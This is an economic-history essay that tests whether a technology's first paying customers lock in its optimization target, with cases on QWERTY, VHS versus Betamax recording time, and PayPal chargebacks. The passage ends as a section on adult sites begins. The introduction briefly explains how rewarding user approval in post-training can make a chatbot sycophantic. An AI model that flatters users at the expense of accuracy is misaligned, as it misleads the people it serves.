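# Does a technology's first profitable use fix what it is later optimized for? Video recorders, online payments, streaming, social media and consumer AI

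## The claim and the economics behind it

Economists who study technology have argued since the 1980s about how much early events determine what a technology becomes. One claim is that whoever first pays for a new technology in quantity shapes the metrics and design norms that govern it, even after other customers arrive. The claim could apply to video recorders, online payments, streaming services or social media. It now matters for AI chatbots too, because their makers are still working out who will pay for them and how.

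The claim has several steps, and each can fail separately. First, a group of customers finds the technology worth paying for. The business earns money from it under some *revenue model*, which sets who pays, for what, and in what unit (per copy, per month, per advertisement, per unit of use). Managers want more of that revenue but can't observe everything that produces it, so they choose a *proxy metric*, an easily measured substitute for a goal that is hard to measure, such as minutes watched for satisfaction. The metric then becomes an *optimization target*, the quantity that a company or a training process is set up to increase, whether or not it is the stated goal. Finally, the target becomes a norm. New staff learn it, internal tools display it, competitors copy it, and it stays in place after the original customers no longer matter to the business.

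If a website's first income comes from advertisers who pay each time a visitor sees an ad, the site earns more when visitors stay longer and see more ads. Its managers therefore start measuring *engagement*, which is how much people use the product, counted in minutes, messages, clicks or sessions. They also measure *retention*, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Engineers run *A/B tests*, in which they show two versions of a page to random groups of users, compare these metrics, and keep the version that scores higher. After a few thousand such tests, the engineers have optimized the site for time spent, although people at the company may never have written that down as its purpose.

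In a chatbot, the chain can also run through training. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers shape its behavior with examples and rewards, a stage called *post-training*. The target at this stage is a *reward signal*, a score for the model's answers that training uses to make high-scoring answers more likely. If users' approval contributes to the score, and users approve of flattery, training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Critics of such a target are concerned with *user wellbeing*, which is how a person's life goes over time rather than whether they liked an answer at the moment.

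Suppose the advertisers leave and the website's readers pay by the month instead. Under the strong version of the claim, the first revenue source *fixes* the target, and the site keeps maximizing minutes. Under the weak version, the first source only *tilts* the target. The site gives minutes more weight than a company founded on subscriptions would, but other goals can outweigh them. A simpler rival to both versions is the *current-revenue explanation*, in which targets follow whatever earns money now. The site would switch from minutes to renewals about as fast as its engineers could manage, and its history with advertisers would have little effect on its target.

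The strong version is a claim about *lock-in*, a state in which an early choice persists because switching costs too much, even after the original reason for it is gone. *Path dependence* is the broader term for an outcome that depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and preferences.

### Four tests

All of these accounts fit equally well with a company that earns its money from advertising and optimizes for minutes of use. We need evidence about timing and about what happened when something changed to tell them apart, so this report applies the same four tests to every case.

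The *order* test is whether the revenue came before the target. If engineers had already adopted a metric when the first customer paid, that customer can't be the reason for it. Revenue dates need some care because young companies often publish a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A run rate of $120 million may be based on a single month of $10 million in revenue.

To establish *mechanism*, we need a record that someone chose the target because of the revenue, such as a memo, a contract, testimony or a description of how engineers trained a model. Without such a record, we know only that the target came after the revenue, and in a growing company almost any target will come after some revenue.

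*Persistence* is whether the target outlasted that revenue. The strong version and the current-revenue explanation predict different results here, so this test does the most to distinguish them. But a case can distinguish them only if the revenue changed. If the first payers are still paying, an unchanged target doesn't favor either one.

The last test, the *cost of leaving*, is whether the company knew of a better target but passed it over because switching was expensive. A company can keep a target after the original source of revenue has gone for other reasons, such as the target suiting the new payers just as well. The notes titled *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* state that nobody switches unless the present value of the gain exceeds the switching cost. Suppose a new metric would earn a company an extra $3 million a year, worth about $30 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent.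 If rebuilding its systems would cost $40 million, the company keeps its old metric.

However, a target that is "better" for users might reduce the company's income. If the company passes over such a target, ordinary profit motives explain the choice without any appeal to history. This supports the current-revenue explanation, even if the result is bad for users.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why the top row of a computer keyboard still spells QWERTYUIOP when computers don't require it. He traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed for a typewriter patent in 1867. In Sholes's machine, the type bars struck the paper from underneath, where the typist couldn't see them. When two bars jammed, each further keystroke printed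 the same letter, and the typist noticed only after lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to make the bars clash less often, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873.

QWERTY was a good layout for that problem. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) describes it as about as close to the best solution as the designers could get with the means they had, and the problem as serious but transient. The claim about first profitable uses follows the same pattern, in which a sensible answer to an early problem remains after the problem has gone.

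QWERTY's early lead was tiny. The machine cost $125, the business nearly went bankrupt in 1878, and the United States had just over 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Other makers found ways to print without jamming type bars, so they could arrange the letters as they liked. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", put DHIATENSOR in the home row, ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these alternative machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

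David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. He names three conditions. The first is technical interrelatedness. A typewriter is worth little without a typist who has memorized its keys, so the machine and the skill form one system. The second is economies of scale across that system. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. The third is that investment in the skill was nearly irreversible. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

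He compares the process to an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The first draw moves the winning color from half the urn to two thirds, but the hundredth can shift the proportions by only about one percentage point, so early accidents matter far more than late ones. In this simplest urn the mix can settle at any proportion. If the returns to being ahead keep growing without limit, one color ends up with nearly the whole urn, and nobody can predict which.

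Besides explaining why one keyboard won, David wrote that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that it was the wrong one came mainly from August Dvorak's rival keyboard of the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that typists retrained on it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

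The buyers of the 1870s did not lock in the keyboard layout, a detail that tends to get lost when people use this history as a parable about first movers. A rival layout could still have won in 1885, but not after enough people had learned to type on the existing one in the 1890s. If the keyboard is a guide, we should look in other technologies for the point when people have built up costly skills, equipment and contracts around a choice, which may be years after the first sale.

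### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its best-known mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The political scientist Scott Page reports that the article has over 13,000 citations in his short introduction to it, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. The model is small enough to work through by hand.

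Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time and must choose on arrival. Before anyone has adopted either, half of the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for all later buyers, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because more people can repair it. Economists call this *increasing returns to adoption*. Buyers arrive in random order, so at first the lead shifts back and forth at random.

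A buyer who prefers B will still choose A once 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) is greater than 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B). This happens when A leads by more than (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20 adopters.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | A's lead | Value of A to a buyer who prefers B | Value of B to the same buyer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 11.0 | 12.0 | B |
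| 45 | 25 | 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 | tie |
| 46 | 25 | 21 | 12.6 | 12.5 | A |

Once A leads by 21, everybody chooses A, which increases its lead and makes it still more attractive. The same happens with B if it gets 21 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the process as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which are lines the walk can cross but never recross. If buyers who face a tie follow their own taste, the standard results for such walks give an average wait of 21 × 21 = 441 buyers before one side wins for good. A lead of ten raises A's chance of winning from one half to 31 in 42, or about 74 percent.

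An early version of the model, in Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), is even closer to the claim about first payers. Arthur wrote that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, and then the conditions change. He suggested modeling this as a run of buyers of one type followed by endless buyers of the other. If the first 30 buyers prefer A and all later buyers prefer B, buyer 31 compares 8 + 3 = 11 for A with 10 for B and takes A. So does everyone afterwards, even though they all naturally prefer B. With only 15 early buyers, the comparison is 9.5 against 10, so buyer 16 takes B, and each later buyer has more reason to do the same.

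So a first market locks in a technology only if it is large enough relative to how much later customers dislike the result. The threshold is the gap in preference divided by the benefit that each adopter adds. If the later buyers' gap were 5 points instead of 2, the early group would need a lead of more than 50 adopters. If the total benefit from other adopters stops growing at, say, 1.5 points, it can't overcome a gap of 2, and both technologies survive. Arthur allowed for this case, in which the gains from experience run out.

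Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, calls a process *state-dependent* if the next outcome depends only on the present state. The current-revenue explanation describes such a process, with "who pays now" as the state. Page applies a theorem that the long-run pattern of a state-dependent process is the same from every starting point if three conditions hold: the number of possible states is finite, the rules for moving between them never change, and every state can be reached from every other, however unlikely the route. For the first payer to matter forever, one of these conditions has to fail. The most likely is the last, which fails if there is some target that a company can no longer reach after leaving it or never taking it. The cost-of-leaving test checks for this. Page adds that the effect of the starting point can take so long to fade that the long run is of no practical interest, so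 the weak version of the claim could still hold where the strong one is false.

He also shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. In one of his examples, two colors of ball both gain from being drawn, but one gains so much more that it takes over the urn from every starting mix. This complicates the claim about first payers. If minutes of use is such a convenient metric that companies drift towards it whoever pays them first, that target would look locked in and pass the persistence test even though the first customers had no influence on it. Comparing products with different first payers would show whether they end up with the same target.

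### Liebowitz and Margolis's reply

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked both the keyboard story and the theory built on it. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in the general magazine Reason, describes their search for the evidence and criticizes the Navy study.

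The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the study compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hides some of the improvement at both ends. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Even if that gain were doubled to 56 percent, the Dvorak group would still be ahead, so the scoring alone doesn't invalidate the result. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether the two groups were alike. The Dvorak typists scored well above average for dexterity, and the report gives no such scores for the others.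 According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test, the Navy experiment was conducted by Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent.

Strong's test for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s favored QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten matched typists who practiced on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Reason presents this as the most compelling evidence against Dvorak. It is better evidence than the Navy's, but each group had only ten people, all of whom already knew QWERTY. The experiment is therefore more useful for deciding whether to retrain staff than for deciding which keyboard a beginner should learn.

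Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute that QWERTY won by luck. Newspapers in 1888 and 1889 reported many typing contests between rival machines. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute in a five-minute test on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Altering an old typewriter's keys cost about $5 in the 1930s, and computer users can now change layouts for free, yet few do. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, the return over a year would exceed 2,000 percent, and at least some employers with large typing pools would probably have retrained their typists.

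David had a partial answer ready. Employers seldom pay for general skills that a worker can take to another job, and he pointed out that it was the wartime Navy, "not your typical employer", that tried the experiment. That would explain a reluctance to make slow investments. It explains much less about one that pays off in two weeks. (Liebowitz and Margolis, for their part, describe the ten days as running from the start of retraining, a stronger claim than David had made.)

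Laboratory evidence has not supported the case for lock-in either. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for cases where participants in a market stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Such an experiment tests whether people can coordinate on a better product, but it can't reproduce ten years of trained habit, which was a large part of David's explanation.

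Their theoretical reply has lasted better than the quarrel over typing speeds. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence:

- In first-degree path dependence an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. Someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life, and the right would have been no better.
- In second-degree path dependence the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. People regret it, and given what they knew it was still a reasonable decision.
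- In third-degree path dependence a better option was known and feasible, its benefits exceeded its costs, and people still failed to take it.

Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and they argue that writers on lock-in make it seem plausible by relying on the other two degrees, which are harmless and very common. They test this on Arthur's example, in which technology A pays its first adopter 10 and technology B pays 4, but B's payoff rises faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. Early buyers choose A, and everyone is stuck with the technology that is worse in the long run. This is an avoidable error only if someone knows that B will overtake A and fails to profit from knowing it. Anyone who owned B could subsidize the first buyers and recover the cost from later ones, as a landowner might offer low rents to attract the first firms to a new town.

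Arthur had in fact excluded all of this by assumption. In his model buyers can't wait, their payoffs don't depend on later buyers, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. He said so openly and called the model deliberately simple. The disagreement then comes down to how often real technologies resemble it. An unowned standard like a keyboard layout comes fairly close, while a product with a rich owner does not. (The contest between video recorder formats, which Arthur's followers also cite, falls in between.)

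The reply also has a weakness. Because it counts the costs of arranging a change as real costs, its definition can be used to rule out avoidable errors whatever the facts were, by assuming that if no one made a change, the costs must have exceeded the benefits. Showing whether an error was avoidable therefore requires independent evidence of what people knew and what a switch would have cost, which a company's internal records can sometimes supply.

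Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have durable effects, but deny that markets commonly keep a known and avoidable mistake. This leaves room for the claim about first payers, because first- or second-degree path dependence alone could let a first revenue source fix a company's target for decades. Only third-degree path dependence would justify calling the result a failure and expecting that someone could correct it at a profit.

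### From keyboards to companies

An optimization target usually has one owner, a company that can decide to change it, whereas no typist in 1900 could change the country's keyboards. Network effects among strangers therefore can't be the main reason a target persists. For the claim to hold, something else must keep the target in place, inside the company or in the businesses connected to it.

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended path dependence to organizations. He argued that shared experience gives people consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction. He also argued that an organization's information channels and codes resemble durable capital, like a building or a machine. A company that has judged ten years of A/B tests by minutes of use has such an asset. If it switches to a measure of satisfaction, its engineers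 can no longer use the old results to tell what works, and advertisers whose contracts are based on views will still want view counts.

Sociologists had reached a similar idea earlier. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep features that reflect the conditions in which they were founded. Founders choose from the forms available at the time, and a form that works tends to survive because it becomes the accepted way of doing things. He gave the example of the building trade, which kept a type of organization older than the factory, with craft workers, specialized subcontractors and craft unions.

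Later researchers call this *imprinting*. *Imprinting Effects of Entrepreneurs in Family Owned Firms* quotes a 2013 definition by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, in which an organization takes on features of its environment during a brief period of susceptibility, and these features "persist despite significant environmental changes in subsequent periods". This is nearly identical to the persistence test. Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, cites studies in which the effect lasts for hundreds of years. But he also counts later moments, such as going public or changing the main business, as sensitive periods alongside founding. If so, a company that changes its revenue model may be imprinted again, and the first payer would then lose its special position. This fits the weak version of the claim much better than the strong one.

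The evidence on how imprints persist is mixed. In a paper on US banks, *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, Marquis proposes that banks founded in places and times that encouraged coordination between units should be readier, much later, to grow by acquisition. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips followed a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after founding it, to see how its early character could persist without them. *Imprinting through inheritance*, which traces firms through their lineages, reports that the conditions of an era strongly influenced how entrepreneurial the first generation of firms was but had no direct influence on later generations, which took after their parent firms instead. On that finding, a young company would need to descend from an older firm to inherit its optimization target, and entering the same industry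 would not be enough. These studies concern structures, capabilities and habits of mind rather than metrics, so applying them to minutes or clicks is an inference.

Imprinting is about why a target might persist. The usual explanation for the harm a target does while it is in force comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 analyzed employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, paying for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others.

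Suppose a team has ten working days to spend on an advice service. A day spent increasing minutes of use is worth 2 to the company in the long run. A day spent making the advice more accurate is worth 5, but nobody can observe accuracy until years later. On a flat salary, the team splits its time evenly out of professional habit and produces 5 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 35. If the company pays a bonus for minutes, the team moves all its days to minutes and works two extra days, producing 12 × 2 = 24. Measured output more than doubles, from five days' worth to twelve, but total value falls by almost a third, even before subtracting the bonus.

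Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay no bonus, even for work that is easy to measure. The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. Where work on one also helps the other, as when a faster page pleases visitors and wastes less of their time, a bonus for the measurable task can raise both. The result doesn't depend on history. The bonus distorts effort for as long as the company pays it, and the distortion should end when the bonus does, as the current-revenue explanation implies. But the remedy is easier for an employer than for a company facing its own customers, because advertisers will keep paying for minutes of users' time even if a manager stops rewarding staff for them.

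## Video recorders, 1975 to 1990: home recording, rental and adult tapes

The videocassette recorder (VCR) became a mass-market product in the decade after 1975. At its peak, about nine in ten American households owned one, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Going to the Tape* (2017). Two incompatible formats competed for this market, Sony's Betamax and the VHS format of the Victor Company of Japan (JVC). The popular story that pornography decided the contest is mostly wrong. In that story, Sony kept adult films off Betamax, so the people who wanted them bought VHS, and the first profitable use of home video thus determined the standard for everyone. The contest did lead manufacturers to optimize the number of hours a machine could record on one cassette, and the origin of that target is well documented.

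Television stations bought video recorders before households did. The California company Ampex invented a recorder for stations in 1956 and charged more than $50,000 for it. In 1971 Sony designed the U-Matic, which put the tape in a cassette. It was still too large and expensive for most homes, but schools and other institutions bought it. By 1974 companies around the world were developing six incompatible designs for home use, according to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), the most detailed history of the contest.

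### One hour, two hours, four hours

Sony demonstrated the Betamax to the American television maker RCA in September 1974. Earlier that year, RCA had given 200 of its own recorders to American customers as a trial and concluded that a home machine needed to run for at least two hours. RCA abandoned its recorder because it could see that Sony's technology was far ahead, but it didn't adopt the Betamax, which ran for only one hour. In December, JVC's parent company Matsushita, which owned the Panasonic brand, also questioned the one-hour limit. JVC was already designing VHS to run for two hours.

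By then Sony had started tooling its factory, and changing the design would have meant expensive modifications to the equipment. Sony launched the one-hour Betamax in Japan in spring 1975, at 229,800 yen (about $800), and in the United States in February 1976.

Betamax's one-hour limit seems to have come from Sony's U-Matic, where an hour was enough for news segments and short interviews, according to Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*. Sony also wanted a small cassette, which left less room for tape. If Hall is right about the U-Matic, this is a modest example of early paying customers shaping a later product, because Sony kept a specification that suited professionals when it built a machine for people with different needs. A 1978 Japanese survey with 187 responses found that the average home recording lasted 67 minutes, slightly longer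 than the first Betamax could record.

JVC launched VHS in Japan in October 1976 with two hours of recording time, and Sony matched that time five months later. RCA was negotiating to buy recorders from Matsushita and sell them under its own name. In February 1977 RCA asked for a machine that "could record a football game", which meant at least three hours. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers, who halved the width of each recorded track and slowed the tape down. Within two months they had a four-hour machine. By the end of March Matsushita had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 of them that year.

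The extra recording time reduced picture quality somewhat. JVC's staff called the change a "bastardization" of VHS, and JVC didn't sell such a machine under its own brand until 1979. So the engineers could have favored either picture quality or recording time, and they chose recording time because of a large order.

| Year | Longest Beta recording | Longest VHS recording | Beta machines produced | VHS machines produced | VHS share |
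|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1 hour | none | 20,000 | none | 0% |
| 1976 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 175,000 | 110,000 | 39% |
| 1977 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 424,000 | 339,000 | 44% |
| 1978 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 594,000 | 878,000 | 60% |
| 1979 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 851,000 | 1,336,000 | 61% |
| 1980 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 66% |

Figures from Cusumano and colleagues show that Beta production kept rising after VHS overtook it in 1978, reaching six million machines in 1984. By then VHS had 80 percent of the total, and in 1988 it had 99.7 percent. Sony itself began making VHS recorders that year, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

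### Alliances, then rental

Recording time can't explain all of this, since Sony was usually only months behind. Cusumano and colleagues put more weight on alliances. Sony didn't want to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a Betamax license in July 1975, Sony refused because the machine wasn't yet perfected, and Hitachi adopted VHS that December. JVC supplied finished machines to its partners and let them help improve the design. It also signed up most of the large European brands not tied to the Dutch company Philips, which had its own format.

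Matsushita added manufacturing capacity, and in 1978 the VHS companies could make 126,000 machines a month, compared with 65,000 for the Beta companies. RCA cut its prices in August 1977, when the American television maker Zenith was paying Sony $100 more for each Beta machine than RCA paid for each VHS machine. General Electric, Magnavox and others joined the VHS side because they expected RCA's choice to become the American standard.

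From here the contest looks like Arthur's adoption model, in which each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. However, JVC and Matsushita built the early lead deliberately, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect a technology's owners to do, rather than getting it from a random run of buyers. The market also didn't settle on a much worse product. Hall puts the horizontal resolution of the original Betamax at 250 lines and that of VHS at 240, and Betamax lost even that advantage with Sony's two-hour mode in 1977.

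Renting films became a big business only after VHS was ahead. Studios and distributors at first preferred to sell cassettes, but American copyright law allowed shops to rent out cassettes they had bought. Customers liked the price of renting. In the mid-1980s a film cost $1 to $5 to rent for a day or two and roughly $25 to $80 to buy, and rentals usually made up 80 to 99 percent of retailers' transactions, according to Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*.

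A rental shop has limited money for stock, so it favors the format that most of its customers own, which gives new customers another reason to buy it. RCA had encouraged this in 1978 by including two films from the distributor Magnetic Video with each VHS recorder. Magnetic Video soon had the capacity to copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. The Los Angeles Times' *Beta Losing Ground to VHS in Battle of Formats* reported that by 1985 nearly 40 percent of video merchants in one poll dealt only in VHS. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won without rental, but more slowly. In their view, rental removed Beta's chance of surviving as a second format, perhaps for people who wanted high-quality recordings.

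Longer tapes helped rental up to two hours, because most feature films fit on a two-hour cassette. Paramount charged about $60 for most of its films and $80 for those that needed two tapes. JVC may have had films in mind from the start, whether people taped them from television or bought them. But six-hour recording didn't help people who rented two-hour films. It helped people who left the recorder running while they were out. By Waterman's figures, dealers bought 57 million blank cassettes and 9.5 million prerecorded ones in 1983. The comparison understates how much people watched films, because a shop could rent out the same one dozens of times, but recording had plainly not died out.

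### What adult tapes did and did not do

The historian of technology Jonathan Coopersmith has made the best-known scholarly case for pornography's influence on new media. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* describes the recurring pattern he found. People who want pornography buy a new medium while it is still expensive and awkward. They help create a market and gain experience with the technology, then a larger mainstream market follows and the adult share shrinks. After the Second World War, camera shops quietly rented out sex films, which helped sell home projectors. In the early years of Minitel, a French online service that predated the web, between a third and a half of the traffic was sexual. Adult businesses were also early internet retailers and helped develop ways of verifying payments.

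According to Coopersmith, adult tapes reached shops in 1977 and made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years, but their share had fallen below 25 percent by the mid-1980s. American Heritage reports that they arrived a year before regular Hollywood releases. The gap may have been shorter, because Magnetic Video signed a contract in 1977 to distribute Twentieth Century Fox films on tape.

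The "more than half" figure has a contemporary source, although it isn't clear that Coopersmith relied on it. *Report on Home Video* (Lennon, 1980), an industry survey for Canada's Department of Communications, says that in 1979 the polling company Gallup put the X-rated share of "programming sales" at 60 percent. Lennon doesn't explain how Gallup got the number, or whether it is a share of tapes or of revenue. The two shares could be very different. At one rental library, Video King, adult titles were about 30 percent of the tapes sold and 65 percent of the revenue, because the company marked them up by almost 100 percent and other tapes by 8 to 13 percent.

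The shares of sales that other dealers reported to Lennon's sources varied widely, but nearly all were falling. Adult tapes had dropped from 85–90 percent of sales to 75 percent at one company and from 50 to 35 percent at another. Calvista, a large producer of adult tapes, estimated that shops sold between 960,000 and 1.4 million of them in 1979. Waterman's total for prerecorded cassettes that year is 2.6 million, so Calvista's estimate implies a share of 37 to 54 percent. The comparison is rough, because Calvista's figure is a guess at retail sales and Waterman's is a count of shipments to dealers, but it suggests that "about half" is reasonable for the late 1970s. By 1983 adult films were 14 percent of wholesale volume.

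A 2014 article that Hall criticizes also inflated the figure, putting erotic films at over half of all *videotape* sales. Most tapes sold were blank. Dealers bought 10 million blank cassettes in 1979, so even Calvista's higher estimate would be only about 11 percent of all cassettes sold.

Adult tapes plausibly sped up adoption a little, but most of the evidence on why people bought recorders points to other reasons. In autumn 1978 the ratings company Arbitron surveyed 300 owners, who were not a random sample, and 53 percent said they had bought the machine to record programs while they were at work or asleep. Gallup, which supplied the 60 percent figure, also found that prerecorded programming was not yet enough to make people buy a recorder. Some owners would have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they had bought a VCR for pornography, so tape sales are a useful check. Cusumano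 and colleagues report that three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no prerecorded tapes. Even if all the remaining owners had bought their machines for adult films, they would account for only a quarter of recorder sales, leaving aside rented, borrowed and pirated tapes. Adult films probably mattered more to the early video shops, which earned high margins on them before Hollywood released many films on tape.

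The case that adult films decided which format won is much weaker. Publishers also sold them on Betamax. Brentwood Video, for example, offered its films on both formats, according to Lennon. Sony's policy against adult material applied only to tapes that Sony produced itself, according to research by the writer Patchen Barss that Digital Trends summarizes. Independent companies could copy whatever they liked onto Beta cassettes, and they had good reason to, because at the end of 1977 Beta still led VHS in total machines produced, by 619,000 to 449,000. Barss says adult producers preferred VHS for its longer running time, as everyone else did.

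The two-hour recording target cannot have come from adult tapes, because JVC was working towards it by 1974, about three years before those tapes reached the shops. RCA's trial had also pointed to two hours by then. The four-hour target came in 1977, around the time adult tapes went on sale, but RCA asked for it so that people could record football.

### Sony v. Universal

Engineers had designed these machines to record television, but for eight years it was uncertain whether American courts would allow it. In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony for copyright infringement because Betamax owners were recording the studios' programs. The studios demanded that Sony stop selling the machine or modify it so that it couldn't record copyrighted material.

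Part of the studios' concern was that viewers with a recorder could skip commercials. Advertisers would then pay the networks less, and the networks would pay the studios less, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Sony Corp. v. Universal Studios* explains. In Arbitron's survey, 58 percent of owners said they used the pause button to leave things out while recording a program they were watching, and nearly all of them left out commercials.

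A trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979, and an appeals court reversed the decision in 1981. On January 17, 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* It held that recording a broadcast at home to watch later, known as time-shifting, was fair use. It also held that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by some owners, because the recorder had substantial lawful uses.

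The ruling came too late to affect the contest between formats, and it protected VHS machines as much as Sony's. But it let manufacturers keep selling the machines for home recording. If the studios had won, a court might have ordered changes to the machines regardless of what buyers wanted.

The videodisc player, which could play films but not record, gives some idea of how VCRs would have sold without recording. RCA's player cost less than most VCRs, but in 1983 dealers bought 4.1 million VCRs and 0.3 million disc players, and RCA stopped making its player the next year. Waterman attributes the difference to recording. Discs also had far fewer titles and a weaker rental trade, so recording may not explain all of it.

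### The four tests applied to recording time

The order test counts against the strong version of the claim. JVC settled on a two-hour recording time before it or Sony had sold a home machine, so the first buyers can't have been the reason. The companies were guessing how people would use a recorder, and RCA also relied on a trial in which nobody paid. The move to four hours came after the first sales, when the industry had already made about 300,000 Beta and VHS machines. But the request came from a new customer with a large order to place, as the current-revenue explanation predicts.

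The evidence in this case is strongest on mechanism. We know who asked for the longer recording time, when, what it was for, how many engineers worked on it and how many machines the resulting contract covered. No similar record connects recording time to adult films or rental shops.

Persistence is harder to judge because home recording, the original use, remained profitable. Recording times kept rising after rental took off, but owners were still buying tens of millions of blank tapes a year, so the increase is weak evidence for either explanation. The DVD players that arrived in 1997 are more informative. They were built to play discs, most couldn't record, and they quickly displaced the VCR. Twenty years of competition over recording time didn't stop manufacturers from selling playback-only machines once they could earn more from playing films.

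Companies could change their target for recording time fairly easily, but changing tape format was much harder. Sony heard in 1974 that one hour was too short, but launched anyway because its factory was already tooled for the design. Switching costs did make Sony pass over a better target, but only until March 1977. Matsushita doubled its own recording time in two months. Format was harder to change because owners had collections of tapes, and shops had stock, that wouldn't play on the other machine. Sony held out until 1988, by which time almost nobody else was making Beta.

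## Online payments, 1994 to 2026: adult sites, auctions and fraud control

A business that takes cards online has to keep down the share of payments that customers later dispute. If that share rises too far, the card companies can fine the business or stop it from taking cards. Telephone sellers were struggling with disputed charges before the web had any shops. Adult sites were valuable early customers for several payment companies, but PayPal, which left the best record of its fraud controls, handled mostly auction payments. This history weakens the popular claim that pornography sites built the systems that made online payment work, which resembles the claim that adult tapes brought about the victory of VHS.

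### Who bears the loss

A card payment involves two banks. The *issuer* gave the buyer the card, and the *acquirer* accepts card payments for the seller, often through a processing company. Visa or Mastercard runs the network between them and enforces its rules. When a buyer types a card number into a website, the processor passes it to the issuer, which approves or declines the payment within seconds. Approval means the card is valid and has enough credit, but it doesn't prove that the person typing owns the card.

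If the cardholder later denies making the purchase, or complains that the goods never came, the issuer can reverse the payment, which is called a *chargeback*. The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the seller. In a shop, the issuer generally bore the loss from a stolen card if the seller had followed the rules and obtained a signature. Websites had no signatures, and PayPal's contracts made it responsible for every chargeback unless it had the cardholder's physical signature, according to the company's *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report for 2001.

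PayPal's average payment in 2001 was $51. A business receiving that amount paid PayPal 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, or $1.78. If the sender used a credit card, PayPal paid out 1.9 percent plus 15 cents, or $1.12, and kept 66 cents. One unrecovered chargeback of that size therefore equaled the margin on more than 75 good card payments. A loss rate of 1.3 percent would have used up the whole margin on card payments, before staff costs.

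The banks also penalized a high chargeback rate. If chargebacks exceeded 1 percent of PayPal's card volume, its processor and bank could demand a reserve equal to 30 to 120 days of chargebacks. So a seller had to watch its chargeback rate as well as the money it was losing.

### Adult sites and the claims of being first

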